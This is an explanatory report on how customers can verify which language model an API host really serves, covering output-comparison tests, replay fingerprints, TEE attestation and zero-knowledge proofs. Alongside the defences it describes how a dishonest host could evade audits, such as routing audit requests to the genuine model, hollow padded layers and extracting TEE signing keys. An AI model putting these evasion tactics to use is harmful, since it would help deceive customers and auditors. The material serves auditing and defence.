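The single space alone made the MMD test flag three of the five models. The gap between AgentProv and the two older text tests is too large to be due to chance, but the 7% figure is imprecise, because one false alarm in 15 trials is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 30%. All five models were also small.

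AgentProv examines which tools a model calls instead of what it writes. Many models can now call tools, which are outside programs that do things like send an email or add a calendar entry. The auditor gives the model a neutral request and several equally suitable tools, such as three email services, in random order. Models acquire consistent preferences among such tools in training. An instruction to be polite to customers will probably change a model's wording but not which email service it picks.

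The main version of the test repeats each of 20 tool choices 50 times, for 1,000 requests. It calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that equals 1 if two calls chose the same tool for the same task, then runs a permutation test. Among 36 open-weight models of up to 14 billion weights, it distinguished all 630 pairs and never flagged a model as different from itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models.

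AgentProv is much worse at detecting partial substitution. When the researchers mixed answers from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the measured distance closely followed the r² rule. After they subtracted the small distance between two samples of GPT-4o, 60% substitution gave 36% of the full distance, as the rule predicts. The test missed GPT-4o-mini when it handled half the requests. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the test missed even 60% substitution. Wang and colleagues argue that a host must serve the genuine model for a substantial share of requests to avoid detection, which limits its savings. But a host that could go undetected while sending half its requests to a much cheaper model would still save a lot of money.

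A flag caused by a system prompt is a false alarm if the host promised only to run the named weights, but not if it promised an unmodified model. Zhu and colleagues say a test should catch a hidden prompt that weakens a model's safeguards. *API-TAIL* allows for a generic system prompt, but in simulated audits it still flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own prompt, 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones.

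Running both kinds of test can help narrow down the cause. If a text test flags an endpoint and AgentProv does not, a changed prompt or template is more likely than a different model. Wang and colleagues interpret several of their results on nine live endpoints this way. The MMD test accepted only one of the nine, AgentProv accepted seven, and five reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were correct.

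### Which differences the tests find reliably

Tests that compare an API's answers with those of a reference model reliably detect substitution when the host uses another model for every request and the reference runs with the same settings as the API. They also detect some 4-bit copies and fairly light fine-tuning, but an auditor who treats every such difference as cheating will accuse many honest hosts. The tests usually miss 8-bit copies, so it is almost impossible to check a host's claim about precision above 4 bits from text alone.

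A host that uses a substitute model for only some requests is easier to catch if the substitute's answers differ clearly from the advertised model's. Two hundred requests are usually enough to detect another developer's model answering 10% of them, but may not be enough if the substitute is the previous release of the advertised model. A host can also recognise an auditor's requests and send them to the genuine model, or train a substitute to imitate that model's answers, so passing a test doesn't prove that the host is honest.

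### What reference a customer needs

Each test needs something trustworthy to compare the endpoint with. The request counts below come from the trials described above.

| Test | Reference | Requests to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | sampled answers | 250 |
| Rank test | the weights | one per prompt |
| LLMmap | answers from a list of known models | 8 |
| Single-token test | sampled answers | about 120 |
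| IRIS | sampled answers, ideally with likely substitutes | 80 |
| API-TAIL | the weights | 200 |
| AgentProv | sampled tool choices | 500 to 1,000 |

For an open-weight model, the best reference is a verified copy of the weights running on the customer's own or rented hardware. The customer can then run all seven tests and try different prompts and settings to see whether an innocent change would explain a difference. A customer who can't afford the hardware could use another host as the reference, but hosts can differ even when they serve the same model. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same open-weight model, so a mismatch wouldn't show which host was at fault, or whether either was.

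The rank test and API-TAIL require the weights, so a customer can't use them on a closed-weight model. The remaining tests need reference answers from the official endpoint or a licensed host. These answers should be recent and use the same dated version and settings as the API being tested. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own API and found no differences.

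Customers who can't reach the official endpoint have to rely on reference answers that someone else collected, which may be out of date. Bruckner warns that fingerprints drift as developers update their models, but he did not measure the drift over several months. Without any trusted reference, a customer can still compare answers from several resellers, but agreement would be weak evidence because they may all buy from the same supplier.

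## How can a host of an open-weight model let others check its work?

A host can use settings that others can reproduce, so anyone with the same weights can run its answers back through the model and check whether the model would have written them. This check, called replay, can detect 8-bit precision, which tests of text alone usually miss. It also works on a customer's ordinary requests, so the verifier doesn't need special audit questions that the host could recognise. The verifier does need hardware that can run the model and, for most checks, the host's cooperation.

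### Replaying an answer

Suppose a customer receives a 500-token answer. The host had to generate it one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the host's processors had to reread the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can run the prompt and all 500 tokens through the model in one pass. This gives the model's scores for the next token at every position, and the verifier checks each returned token against them.

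*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that processing a finished text this way can achieve three to five times the throughput of generating it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, claims that checks can be up to 100 times faster, but that figure seems to compare elapsed time, not the work done per processor.

### Why exact comparison fails

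The simplest check would be to generate the answer again and see if it is identical, but the two answers can differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the chip, the software and the batch (the group of requests the host processes together).

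These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeat runs differed from the first run in at least one token. Replay handles these differences better than generating the answer again, because the verifier follows the host's tokens and one mismatch doesn't change the text that follows.

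Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation isn't random. When he fixed the chip model, software, number format, batch size and how the work was split across chips, repeat runs gave results identical to the last bit. The only randomness he found came from a few programs for quantized models, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. He also wrote an emulator that reproduced the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor.

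If a host recorded its set-up and the batch size at each step, a verifier could demand an exact match. Cankaya wants this for international agreements on AI, where a rival could hide messages or extra computation within any tolerance the verifier allowed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that in some models an answer can also depend on the other requests in the batch, which would be a problem because a verifier can't ask for other customers' prompts. In Cankaya's tests, answers depended on the number of other requests but never on their content.

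A host can instead make its software give the same result for any batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 models. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that enforces identical results so that an equality check can settle disputes. But many commercial hosts run their own software on a mixture of chips, so the methods below allow small numerical differences.

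### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, removes the deliberate randomness from the comparison. Software generates the random numbers for choosing tokens from a starting value called the seed. If the host and the verifier use the same seed and the same procedure, they should nearly always choose the same token. For each position, the check works like this:

1. The host's model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit.
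2. The host uses the seed to draw a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies this noise by the temperature, adds it to the logit, and returns the token with the highest total. This selects tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model assigns.
3. The verifier replays the answer, computes its own logits, adds the same noise, and finds the token it would have chosen.
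4. The divergence score is the verifier's total for its preferred token minus its total for the host's token.

If v is the verifier's token, t the host's, ℓ the verifier's logits, g the noise and T the temperature, the score is:

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[t] + T·g[t])

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the prompt is "The sky is", and the temperature is 1. The verifier calculates:

| Word | Logit | Noise | Total |
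|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| clear | 4.20 | 1.11 | 5.31 |
| grey | 3.90 | 0.90 | 4.80 |
| falling | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

"Clear" has the verifier's highest total, so a host that returned "clear" would score 0. An honest host with a different chip might compute logits of 5.01 for "blue" and 4.19 for "clear". Its totals would be 5.31 and 5.30, so it would return "blue" and score 5.31 − 5.30 = 0.01. A host running a 4-bit copy might compute logits of 4.70 for "blue", 3.90 for "clear" and 4.30 for "grey". "Grey" would then have the host's highest total, 5.20, so the host would return "grey" and score 5.31 − 4.80 = 0.51.

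One such score proves little, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. It caps the scores to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models and report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, though this was true only of the two smaller ones. For the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest host on an older chip matched 97% of the time, and one using different software matched 95%. They left the host with different software out of their main honest group because it diverged about as much as a host that stored the model's working memory in 8 bits.

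A high match rate is weak evidence by itself, since 4-bit copies also matched on 92–93% of tokens. Detection depends mostly on the size of the gaps and the number of tokens checked. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch of 300 tokens from a 4-bit copy scored higher than an honest batch 99.9% of the time (a measure called the AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing). For thresholds that falsely flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the equivalent figure was 97.7%. With 1,000 tokens, both figures reached 100%. The 8-bit working memory took a few thousand tokens to detect reliably.

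The method failed to detect a host that used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest group included different chips. Even with 10,000 tokens, the AUC was only 77%, and under the 1% limit the test did no better than chance. This is partly because the host with the wrong temperature used the same type of chip as the verifier and matched on 99% of tokens, more than the honest host on the older chip. When the comparison included only hosts with the verifier's own set-up, the method could detect the change within a few thousand tokens.

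A simpler statistic, the average probability that the verifier's model gives the returned tokens, did detect the change in temperature across different chips. It doesn't require a shared seed, but a dishonest host can manipulate it. The researchers made the average for a 4-bit copy match the genuine model's by lowering the copy's temperature. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because changing the temperature doesn't make the copy produce the same token as the genuine model for each draw of noise.

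### Activation fingerprints

A host can also send evidence from the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. These reveal a changed model even when the chosen token is the same. Llama 3.1-8B's last layer has 4,096 activations per token, or 8,192 bytes, so hosts need to send a shorter summary.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) keep only the 128 largest activations, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less than small ones, which can even cancel to zero. The host encodes the positions and values of these activations as a polynomial and sends only its coefficients. If there were only two activations, 40 at position 3 and 60 at position 7, the polynomial would be 5x + 25, and the host would send 5 and 25. The verifier replays the answer, finds its own largest activations, and puts their positions into the polynomial. If they are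 also at 3 and 7, it recovers 40 and 60 to compare with its own values. If one is at position 8 instead of 7, the polynomial gives 65, a meaningless value that probably won't match.

The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude, or if the finer digits differ too much. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Using a different model changed more than 120, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit precision. They think the two might be distinguishable only if the host and verifier use the same set-up.

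Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, instead compresses the activations by taking a few random weighted sums of all of them, with the weights set by a second shared seed. The host sends these sums, and the verifier measures how far they are from the ones it computes itself. Random sums roughly preserve the distance between two long lists of numbers, so a large difference in the activations usually shows up in the sums.

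Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 99.9%. Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token to detect 8-bit working memory equally well in Llama 3.1-8B, and TOPLOC needed about 0.6. When the Qwen model ran on a different chip from the verifier's, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes and TOPLOC about 32.

### Consistency with the model is not proof of generation

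A matching fingerprint shows that the genuine model produces these activations when given this text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could have a small model write the answer, run the large model over it once, and send valid fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Karvonen and colleagues describe fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

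They also argue that such a host gains little, because it still has to run the correct model. But their own figures suggest that it could save a good deal. If running the large model over a finished text costs 25% as much as generating the text with that model, and generating it with the small model costs 10% as much, the host pays 35% of what an honest host would.

Token-DiFR is much harder to cheat this way, because the small model's tokens would also have to match the large model's choices for that seed. The customer should choose the seed, because otherwise a host could try several and report the one that best fits its answer. The researchers recommend running both kinds of check when the stakes are high.

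Many hosts legitimately speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces each one. This preserves the large model's output distribution. To check the output, Token-DiFR would need a record of which tokens were accepted and which were replaced. Karvonen and colleagues outline how a host could record this, but they haven't tested it.

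### Checking selected layers

So far, the verifier has had to run the whole model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this. The host first sends a commitment, a short value that binds it to the activations at every layer. The verifier then asks for particular activations from layers it chooses. The host reveals those values with a proof that they match the commitment, and the verifier recalculates them from the published weights. The verifier recalculates only a few numbers, so it can use an ordinary processor.

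For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method added 98.6 milliseconds to a host's ten-second run, and verification took 12 milliseconds. The method detected 96% of attacks, and TOPLOC detected 83%. It caught 90% of hosts that switched to 4-bit weights, and TOPLOC caught 62%. The comparison probably favours the new method, because the team designed several of the attacks to leave the last layer almost unchanged, and TOPLOC examines only that layer.

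The chance of catching a change depends on what the verifier samples. Suppose it has a 50% chance of selecting the altered layer, 10% of that layer's activations are wrong, and it checks 20 of them. Its chance of finding at least one error is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44%. Layers that influence the answer more are worth checking more often. But a host that knew the verifier always checked the same layers could alter the others undetected, so Baser and colleagues recommend choosing some layers at random.

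The commitment scheme also relies on someone setting it up honestly and destroying the secret numbers used to do so. The objection to fingerprints seems to apply here too, since the checks cover the activations for a given text, not how the host chose each token.

### Spot-checks at temperature zero

A customer can do one kind of replay without the host's help. At temperature zero, a model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so sampling adds no noise and the customer doesn't need a shared seed. The customer runs the host's answer through their own copy of the model and measures how far each returned token's logit falls below the highest logit at that position.

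In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1-8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens for each. For comparison, they ran the model themselves at full 16-bit precision and in three configurations that cost less to run. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit version, and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

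The results look quite different from those of Gao and colleagues in 2024, who found that DeepInfra did better than Groq. The hosts may have changed since then, and the two audits used different tests and prompts.

A dishonest host can easily defeat this check by running the genuine model only when the temperature is zero. Most customers use higher temperatures, so the host would still save money on nearly all its traffic. Some endpoints ignore the temperature setting, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current frontier models may not accept one. A customer who finds a large difference should first check whether the host applied the requested temperature.

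### Random checks of ordinary requests

With a shared seed or fingerprints, customers can check requests they would have sent anyway. They record their traffic and randomly pick requests to check after the answers arrive, so the host can't give those requests special treatment. *INTELLECT-2* used TOPLOC this way. The project rewarded contributors for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones, and contributors didn't know which batches it would check.

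If a host cheats on a fraction r of requests and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of including at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 10%, 30 checks give a 96% chance. At r = 1%, it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%. Those 300 checks are about as informative for a million requests as for ten thousand. If they all pass, the customer can be fairly confident that the host cheated on no more than about 1% of requests during that period, but can't be sure about any particular unchecked answer.

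This calculation assumes that the verifier can judge each answer separately, which is often impossible with Token-DiFR. A short answer may not contain enough tokens to reveal a 4-bit copy. Combining answers doesn't solve the problem if the host cheats only occasionally, because the honest answers dilute the evidence. Activation fingerprints suit these checks better because they can identify a 4-bit copy from a few tokens.

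False alarms also add up. At a false-positive rate of 1% per answer, 300 checks of an honest host would produce three flags on average. The verifier should either use a much stricter threshold for each answer or accuse the host only when it gets clearly more flags than chance would produce.

### What replay requires

The verifier has to see both the prompt and the answer. A customer with the hardware to replay its own requests reveals nothing new, but one without it would have to give its conversations to someone else. Baser and colleagues object that TOPLOC also exposes the model's internal states. This adds little risk for an open-weight model, since a verifier with the text and the weights can calculate those states itself.

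The host must disclose everything that affects the calculation, including the system prompt, template, precision and sampling settings. Token-DiFR also requires the host to accept a seed and reveal how it turns the seed into noise. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that hosts adopt the sampling procedure in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The procedure takes a few dozen lines of code and has little effect on speed. Hidden prompts are a bigger obstacle, because a verifier who doesn't know what a host added will replay the wrong input and may flag an honest host's answer.

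Replaying a sample of answers costs little, but keeping the model ready to run may be expensive. Generating text with an open-weight model costs a few dollars per million tokens, so generating 300 answers of 500 tokens each would cost well under a dollar, and replaying them would cost even less. But the verifier needs enough processor memory for the whole model. Baser and colleagues measured 71 GB for a TOPLOC verifier with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the largest open-weight models need far more. It would make sense for one independent verifier to serve many customers, if they were willing to share their prompts.

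Outsiders can't replay a closed-weight model, so its host would need a proof that keeps the weights hidden. The developer can replay its own traffic to look for faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging all the gaps missed the bug, but averaging only the largest ones detected it within 10,000 tokens. Regular checks like this might have alerted Anthropic sooner to the compiler bug that degraded its models in 2025.

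## Can a host prove what it ran without revealing the weights?

A host can prove which weight file it loaded by running the model on trusted hardware. This slows the model only slightly, but customers have to trust the chip maker and everyone with physical access to the machine. Cryptographic proofs don't need trusted hardware, but producing one takes, at best, dozens of times as long as producing the answer. Both methods show that an answer came from a particular secret file, but customers need other evidence that this file is the advertised model.

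### From the chip to the customer

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. It can also prove to outsiders which code it loaded, a process called remote attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the proof as:

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes its code and signs the hash, together with a nonce, using a secret key that the hardware protects. The nonce is a random number that the customer picks for each check, which stops the host from reusing an old signed report. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

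A language model service needs a longer chain, because the weights, the GPU and the customer's connection all lie outside that first hash. Cai and colleagues describe how to build one. Suppose a fictional host, Dogwood, sells access to a closed-weight model called Heron:

1. Dogwood's CPU starts an encrypted virtual machine that Dogwood's own staff can't read or change. The CPU hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up files, and signs the result.
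2. A program in the start-up files checks the disk, which holds the inference program that runs the model.
3. The virtual machine opens an encrypted channel to a GPU that has its own TEE.
4. The inference program hashes the weight file and checks that the digest is the one for Heron.
5. The inference program creates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
6. The customer checks the signed report and makes sure that its connection uses the key from step 5.

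If any link were missing, Dogwood could answer with another model:

| Missing link | How another model could answer |
|---|---|
| Chip's signature | Dogwood writes the report itself. |
| Hash of the start-up software | Dogwood starts altered software that reports Heron's digest whatever it loads. |
| Disk check | Dogwood leaves the operating system alone and replaces the inference program. |
| GPU's TEE | Dogwood changes the weights in the GPU's memory after the program has hashed them. |
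| Weight digest | The genuine inference program loads a cheaper model. |
| Connection key | Dogwood shows a report from one honest machine and sends requests to another. |
| Customer's check | Dogwood can do any of these things unnoticed. |

The inference program has to be public so that customers can see what it does and work out which hash to expect, but the weights can stay secret. Anyone can calculate the digest of an open-weight model, but Heron's weights are secret, so its customers can confirm only that the name always goes with the same digest. A regulator could still use this to check whether the Heron on sale in June is the one it tested in January. If Dogwood runs Heron under licence, Heron's developer could also publish a signed digest of the secret weights file for customers to compare with Dogwood's report.

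Cai and colleagues measured the TEE's overhead by running Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without it. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced throughput by 15.38%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it reduced throughput by 2.88%, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Throughput with 64 requests matters most to a commercial host, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. But the test covered one small model on one GPU, and the overhead could be different for a model that runs across many GPUs.

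Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services already rent out machines with TEEs, according to Duddu and He, but renting one does not give a host an attested model. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that the basic report from an Intel or AMD virtual machine covers only the machine's state at launch, so the host has to add checks on the inference program and the weights. Customers of a service advertised as "confidential" should therefore ask whether the report covers the weight digest and the connection key. Cai and colleagues built a demonstration endpoint that gave users the hash of the start-up software, the files needed to recalculate it, and a digest of the connection key.

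Some hosts can't use this method on their present hardware because it needs particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

### Physical attacks

Attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys from current TEE platforms. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and equipment that Imamura reports costs less than $1,000. With the keys, the attacker can sign a false report, and the customer would see a valid signature for software that never ran.

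This is a serious problem for attestation by a host, because a host that owns its machines has the access and a motive to cheat. For the audits described below, Imamura suggests using machines that belong to a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider with tightly controlled data centres. This advice applies equally to a host. Customers would then have to trust the cloud provider, which would not help them if the provider was also selling the model.

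When chip makers fix a flaw, they can revoke the affected versions so that old reports no longer pass. This protects customers only if an update can repair the flaw and their software checks for revocations.

### Auditing secret weights

Even a perfect attestation doesn't show Heron's customers how good or safe the model is. They can't download the weights and test them, so Dogwood could register a mediocre model as Heron and truthfully attest to it.

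Imamura proposes running the tests inside a TEE as well. For Heron, this would work as follows:

1. An auditing program with public code starts in a TEE that includes a GPU.
2. Dogwood gives the program its secret weights. The program hashes them and runs an agreed test, such as a benchmark of how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input.
3. The TEE signs a report that contains the weight digest, the test settings and the score.
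4. When customers use the service, Dogwood's server attests to the digest of the weights it has loaded. If the two digests match, the score belongs to the model that is answering.

Dogwood needs to run each test only once per set of weights, and customers never see the weights. But it could run 100 tests and publish only the three most flattering reports. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the tests they require instead of accepting whatever the host presents.

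A benchmark score also can't identify a model, since many models could get the same score. The program could be used more directly to audit a conversion. It could load both the developer's secret original and Dogwood's secret 4-bit copy, repeat the quantization, and sign a report that links their digests. Imamura doesn't describe this use, but his design includes a similar step for software, in which a TEE compiles secret source code and certifies which program it produced.

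The prototype only scans Python scripts for security flaws inside an Intel TEE and does not load any model weights. The accuracy of its reports also depends on the auditing tool, because a TEE will sign a wrong result if the tool is faulty.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof also lets a host prove a statement about a secret file, but relies on mathematics instead of a chip. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure:

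1. The host publishes the model's architecture A and Com(W), a commitment to its secret weights W.
2. The customer sends a prompt x and receives an answer y.
3. The host produces a proof π that weights matching the commitment, run in this architecture, turn x into y.
4. The customer runs a short program, Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), which accepts or rejects the proof.

The customer can read the answer before the proof is ready. The host can also limit proofs to answers that someone picks for an audit.

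Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose a host claims that WX = Y, where:

- W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The checker picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares W(Xr) with Yr instead of repeating the multiplication. Here Xr is (17, 23), so W(Xr) is (63, 143), and Yr is also (63, 143). If the host had changed the 50 to 51, Yr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with thousands of rows, this takes roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. The checker needs W for this test, but zero-knowledge systems use related methods that keep W hidden.

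Producing the proof is the expensive part, because the host has to express every step of the model as equations over whole numbers. Song gives these figures for earlier systems:

| System | Year | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | GPT-2 | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
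| FlashProve | 2026 | a model with 400 billion weights | about 72 times as long, per GPU, as an ordinary host takes to process the input |

The hardware differs, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the largest model on the list grew about thirtyfold in two years. Even so, a host that proved every answer with FlashProve would need far more hardware to generate the proofs than to generate the answers.

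These systems also prove computations done by an integer version of the model, while commercial hosts use floating-point arithmetic. The two versions can give different answers. *Seal, Then Sample* describes an integer version of TinyLlama that at first produced nonsense. After its developers fixed the conversion, it picked the same next token as the original at about 85% of 334,705 positions. A host would have to serve the integer version or be unable to prove many of its honest answers.

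Failed proofs can also leak private information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on numbers hidden inside the model. Song calculates that if honest proofs failed about once in a million answers, someone who sent a million requests could learn something about those numbers.

### Proving a random sample

A host can save time by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the host divides the model into chunks, roughly two per layer, and commits to the numbers that pass between them. It must then prove a randomly drawn set of chunks and always the first and last, because these connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

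On Llama 2-70B, the host committed to 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. Three of the five chunks were drawn at random from a pool of 161, so one audit would find a single wrong chunk in that pool only 1.9% of the time. It would take 160 independent audits to reach a 95% chance of finding it. A host that ran a different model throughout would get many more chunks wrong and be much easier to catch.

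Someone other than the host has to make the random draw that selects which chunks to check. If the draw depended only on the host's own commitments, a dishonest host could keep changing them until the draw missed the incorrect chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. An auditor should therefore record the commitments first and then supply the random number.

This method doesn't yet fully meet a closed-weight host's need for secrecy. The prototype doesn't mask the weights, so its proofs may reveal information about them. It also uses test parameters, and whoever generated them might be able to forge proofs.

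### FlashProve-Next

Liang Song's FlashProve-Next aims to combine sampling with secrecy and to prove the floating-point computation that the host actually ran. It is a November 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, so its claims need review by others.

The host first publishes an identifier, model_id, that commits it to the weights, their number format, the hidden system prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the rounding error allowed in each operation. The host then serves customers with its usual software, while an add-on records the numbers that pass between operations. After an answer, the host commits to this record, and a random challenge selects pieces of the computation, favoring those that take more computing. For each piece, the host proves that the output follows from the recorded input and the committed weights, within the allowed rounding error. It also proves that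 a sample of the answer's tokens follows the committed rule. The proof doesn't reveal which pieces the challenge selected.

The rule for random checks of requests also applies to pieces of a computation. If a share s is wrong, the chance that k samples include a wrong piece is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

If half of the computation is wrong, checking ten samples detects the error 99.9% of the time. If 10% is wrong, checking ten samples detects it only 65% of the time, and reaching 99.9% takes 66 samples. If 1% is wrong, reaching 99.9% takes 688.

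FlashProve-Next needs more samples than this because a dishonest host might keep retrying until it gets a lucky draw. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service and wants the chance of a false acceptance to stay below about one in a trillion. The system samples separately from three pools, which cover processing the input, generating the answer and choosing its tokens. In a single pool, only about 5% of the computation would be wrong if a host received a 10,000-token prompt and generated a 500-token answer entirely with a cheaper model.

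| Threshold s | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song writes that at the default threshold of 50%, a host could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. This is better understood as the limit of the guarantee, because by the formula, 105 samples would almost certainly catch a host with 49% of a pool wrong. But if only 10% of one pool were wrong, the host would escape about once in 64,000 attempts, and a determined cheat could make that many.

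Song chose the threshold because the usual ways of saving money corrupt most of the computation. Using a different model for a request makes essentially every piece wrong. When Song replaced the weights of Qwen3-0.6B with 4-bit versions, pieces making up 68% of the computation failed the check, or 100% by a stricter count.

Long inputs are an exception. A model gives many earlier tokens so little attention that ignoring them changes the output by less than the allowed rounding error. Song estimates that a host with perfect knowledge of which tokens to ignore could save 33–37% of the computation on a 32,768-token text without failing any check.

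The largest test with the full 315 samples used Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights. The whole exchange, including hidden reasoning, came to 152 tokens. The model took 3.84 seconds to run on a consumer GPU, and generating the proof took another 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long. Checking the proof took 12 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A newer version, on a more powerful GPU, took 570 seconds to prove an answer from the same model, about 103 times as long as generating it. This run used 153 samples and a weaker security target, and an outside party supplied the random challenge. In a separate trial with 12 samples, the system accepted an honest answer and rejected all 13 attacks, which included 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt.

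The evidence for larger models is limited. Song proved an answer from Qwen3-4B with only six samples. Even if all six came from the same pool, they would miss a host with errors in half of that pool once in 64 attempts. A test with a 30-billion-weight model covered one component of the system, revealed some of the weights, and did not link the proof to the answer the customer received.

If proving an answer costs 103 times as much as generating it, a host could prove about 1% of its answers before it spent more on proofs than on generating answers. Customers would then depend on random audits of whole answers, much as they do with replay. Thirty random checks would very likely catch a host that cheats on 10% of requests, but with 1% of answers proved, those checks would be spread over about 3,000 requests.

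### A valid proof about a hollow model

In all of these proofs, the host chooses the weights. Gong and colleagues show how a host could exploit this to exaggerate the size of its model.

Suppose Dogwood advertises Heron as an 80-layer model and publishes that architecture. It puts a small model in 20 of the layers and fills the other 60 with weights that pass their input along unchanged. The file has the advertised size and layout. Running all 80 layers gives the same answer as running the 20, so Dogwood runs only the 20 for its customers, using roughly a quarter of the compute. When an auditor asks for a proof, Dogwood can produce a valid one for the full 80 layers.

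The cryptography has worked correctly, because the committed weights do produce that answer. The proof doesn't show how much work Dogwood did, or whether most of the layers contribute anything. Gong and colleagues found that this distinction is easy to miss. A glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, describes such proofs as containing details of the model's size.

Customers might notice that Heron performs poorly for its supposed size, but Gong and colleagues did not test how well customers could detect this. The attack works only if nobody else knows what the weights should be. If the weights were public, anyone could calculate the right commitment and see that Dogwood's didn't match.

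Attestation has the same weakness, since a TEE would correctly report the digest of a hollow file. *Seal, Then Sample* states that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". FlashProve-Next hides the architecture and has customers rely on the official model_id, so they need to know whose identifier to expect, as they do with signed weight digests. The developer can publish the identifier for a licensed host. If the developer is also the host, a proof can show that the developer still uses the weights it committed to, but outsiders have nothing to compare those weights with. An audit inside a TEE could help by measuring the model's abilities or searching the weights for idle layers.

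### Trust, cost and readiness

With every method below, the customer also has to trust whoever confirms that the digest or commitment belongs to the advertised model.

| Method | Whom the customer must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from a TEE | The chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine | 3–15% lower throughput in a test with an 8-billion-weight model | Major clouds rent the hardware, but the host must add the checks on the model |
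| Audit inside a TEE | The same parties, and the makers of the auditing tool | One run of each test per set of weights | The prototype audits only Python code |
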